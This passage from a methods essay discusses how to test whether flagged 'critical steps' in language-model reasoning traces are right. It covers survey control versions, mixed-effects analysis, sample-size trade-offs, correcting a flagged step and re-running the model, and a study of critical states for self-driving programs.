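Finding a cue doesn't prove that people use it. Xu and Gao tested whether models relied on a cue by changing it and leaving the error in place. The reasoning had stopped at the planted error, so they filled in the rest. Models trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy, while models without this training lost at most 9. For a survey, researchers could remove "Wait" and "Hmm" from the flagged step for half of the participants, make a similar edit to another step for the rest, and compare the two groups' votes.

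Researchers can also measure agreement separately on the items where a crude rule misses the flagged step. Xu and Gao call this residual accuracy. In the GPO survey, agreement averaged 73% on the three items where the rule "pick the first step with a wrong value" found the flagged step, and 56% on the other two. Two items are far too few for a conclusion, but in a study of 50 items this comparison would show whether readers agree with the method only when its flag is obvious.

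### Control versions of each item

Readers might agree just as often with a step from a cheaper method, or with any step that looks important. To find out, researchers can put a different step in the flagged step's place and leave the rest of the list alone. Each participant sees an item once, in one of four versions assigned at random:

| Version | Steps on the list, followed by "none of these" |
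|---|---|
| Full | Flagged step, two rivals' picks, neighbouring step, matched random step |
| Flag alone | Flagged step and three random steps |
| Rival alone | A rival's pick and the same three random steps |
| Random only | A fourth random step and the same three random steps |

The full version shows which pick readers prefer when they see them all, but two good picks split the vote. The next two versions avoid this by testing each method's pick against the same weak alternatives. The GPO survey amounts to the flag-alone version without a "none of these" option. If 66% of readers chose the flagged step in that version, and 64% chose the rival's pick when it replaced the flagged step, the 66% would be no reason to prefer the flagging method.

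The random-only version measures how readily people blame a randomly chosen step. If half of them choose "none of these", each of the four random steps gets 12.5% of the votes on average, which is a more realistic baseline than 25%. If hardly anyone chooses "none of these", participants will evidently blame a step from any list, so their agreement with the flag should count for less.

A comparison of two methods is informative only on traces where they pick different steps. If they pick the same step on 30 of 50 traces, only the other 20 help distinguish them. Researchers may therefore want to include extra traces on which the methods differ, as long as they plan this in advance and weight the results afterwards to account for the extra traces.

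Participants should not learn which step the method flagged, even after they answer. Chang and colleagues revealed the model's answer after each question, presented as another user's response, and found no bias in small experiments. The risk of bias is greater with flagged steps, because a participant who sees ten flags may learn what kind of step the method tends to flag and start choosing accordingly.

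### Analysing the answers

As with the GPO results, the analysis should treat both the participants and the traces as samples. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that a mixed model can handle both at once, whereas researchers once had to run separate analyses by participant and by item.

To compare the flag-alone and rival-alone versions, let *p* be the probability that participant *j* chooses the method's step on item *i*, and let *x* be 1 if that step is the flag and 0 if it is the rival's pick. The model is

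log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x* + *c*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ*x*

The left-hand side is the log odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. β₁ is the flag's average advantage over the rival. Some participants choose the methods' steps more readily than others (*a*ⱼ), and participants choose those steps more readily in some traces than in others (*c*ᵢ). The flag's advantage can also vary between participants (*b*ⱼ) and between traces (*d*ᵢ). *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* gives this model without *d*ᵢ, for studies that use different items in each condition. Here both versions use the same traces, so researchers can estimate *d*ᵢ too.

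Suppose β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 0.68. For an average participant and trace, the rival's pick gets 50% of the votes and the flag gets 66%. On a trace where *c*ᵢ is −2, the figures are 12% and 21%. The flag's advantage is the same in log odds on both traces, but it is 16 percentage points on the first and 9 on the second, so a report should include percentages as well as β₁.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rise once the analysis allows for differences between raters, so studies need more data to reach significance. It also notes that public datasets often omit identifiers showing which answers came from the same person. Publishing every answer with an anonymous participant number would provide this information.

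The model reduces each answer to a yes or no, so the report should also give the full vote for every item. On the date puzzle, readers split 22, 16, 9 and 3. A split of 22, 10, 9 and 9 would have produced the same agreement rate, but readers would have had no clear second choice.

### How many items and how many answers

More items improve the estimate far more than extra answers to the same ones. The GPO results allow a rough calculation. The five agreement rates have a standard deviation of 17.1 points. Part of this is noise, because only 50 students answered each item. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the five items is 0.1997, or 1,997 when the rates are in percentage points, so the variation between items beyond this noise is

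√(17.1² − 1,997/50) = 15.9 points

For a study with *n* items and *k* answers to each, the standard error of the average agreement rate is

√(15.9²/*n* + 1,997/(*nk*))

With 50 items and five answers each, the standard error is √(5.1 + 8.0) = 3.6 points. Multiplying it by 2.01, the t-distribution value for 50 items, gives a 95% margin of about 7 points. For five items with 50 answers each, the same method gives the GPO survey's margin of 21 points.

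| Items | Answers per item | Total answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | ±21 points |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | ±13 points |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | ±9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±7 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±5 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | ±5 points |

Yu and colleagues could therefore have cut their margin by about two-thirds without collecting more answers. Going from 50 items to 250 would reduce it only slightly more, and someone has to prepare and check every list.

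These figures are approximate because they rely on a standard deviation from only five items, and the true variation could easily be larger. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the margin would be about ±9 for 50 items and ±32 for five. The calculation also ignores differences between participants. If 25 people answered ten items each and their personal agreement rates varied by 10 points, the margin for 50 items would grow from about 7 points to about 8.

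Studies of other kinds of rating disagree about whether to rate more items or collect more responses per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item on more items. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement, since *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* recommends more responses per item together with measures that use the whole distribution of answers.

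Five answers per item are enough to estimate an average over 50 items, but too few to judge any single item reliably. If readers are evenly divided over a flag, a group of five will still split 4–1 or 5–0 in 38% of cases. Researchers who want to know where readers disagree could collect five answers on each of the 50 items, then raise the total to 50 on ten items drawn at random, which would take 450 more answers.

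Comparing two versions also takes more data than estimating one rate. Suppose the flag's advantage over the rival varies between traces by 16 points, about as much as agreement did. With five answers per version on each of 50 traces, the margin of error for the difference is about ±9 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point advantage and would often miss a smaller one.

All four versions together need 1,000 answers, which would take 100 people answering ten items each. If the traces were as short as those in the GPO survey and people spent three minutes on each, the study would take about 50 hours of participants' time.

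### Correcting the step and re-running the model

Readers can agree with a flag that is wrong about the model, so the study should also test some flags directly. To test a step flagged as a root cause, researchers can correct it and let the model continue, much as Ma and colleagues did with failed runs of AI agents.

In the coat trace, step 3 adds the discounts and gets 35%. The corrected step would combine them as 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 = 32.5%, which is $26 off $80 and leads to the right price of $54. Researchers would then run the model many times from the corrected step and compare the results with restarts from just before step 3 without the correction, which gave 30 successes in 100. If the correction raises this to 95, the mistake in step 3 mattered. Correcting the $25 in step 2 to $20 should change little, because the model never uses that number.

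The test has a bias towards late steps. Writing "$54" into step 5 would repair the trace every time, because the editor would have solved the problem for the model. The person making the corrections should therefore change as little as possible, without knowing which method picked the step, and should treat steps picked by rival methods the same way. Rewording some steps without changing their meaning is a useful control, since any edit can alter what a model writes next. Even then, a successful repair shows only that correcting this step was enough, and correcting another step might have worked too.

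Some flags leave nothing to correct, such as a GPO flag on the healthy doubt in step 4 of the coat trace. A study can test such a flag by re-running the model from before and after the step. These runs must be new, because a method that picks the largest of many noisy rises will usually overestimate that rise.

Researchers can also use repairs to test how well readers' agreement predicts that a flag is right. Suppose most readers accept the flag on 30 of the 50 traces and reject it on 20, and that correcting the flagged step repairs 24 of the first group and 8 of the second. The repair rates are then 80% and 40%, a difference of about three standard errors. Agreement would be a useful sign that a flag is right, and researchers could rely on it more where re-running the model is too expensive. If the two rates were about equal, the votes would not help researchers tell which flags are right.

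### Testing whether the flag helps people

A flag may also be worth having because it helps someone do a task. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, ran a test of this kind with simulated self-driving cars. Yu and colleagues cite the paper among earlier methods for finding critical steps, and the definitions are related. For Huang and colleagues, a situation is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

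max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − mean *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result of taking action *a* in situation *s*, the maximum and mean are over all possible actions, and *t* is a threshold. For example, a small turn of the wheel matters much more when driving close behind a slower car than on an empty road.

The researchers trained two driving programs, one for longer than the other. The programs crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people learned about both programs in one of three ways: from ten critical situations, from randomly chosen situations or from a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control from each program in new situations.

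People who had seen the critical situations were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. This is stronger evidence for the method than agreement would have been, because the critical situations, unlike the random ones, helped people tell a worse program from a better one. But the study compared only two programs, and nobody actually took control. The people who had seen the critical situations also rated the better program higher when asked directly about trust, but not significantly so.

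For reasoning traces, the task could be to write a one-sentence hint that gets the model to the right answer on its next attempt. The hints shouldn't contain the answer, or they would all work equally well. One group would see the trace with the flagged step highlighted, a second with a step chosen by a competing method, a third with a random step, and a fourth with no highlighting. Researchers would give each hint to the model, run it several times, and count the successes. They could also record how long people took to write the hints.

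A test of whether flags help readers find and explain mistakes could rank them differently from a survey. For example, few readers may vote for a flag on the sound step just before a mistake, even if it directs them to the right part of a long trace. Many may choose a flag on the final answer because they can see that the answer is wrong, though the flag may not help them explain why.
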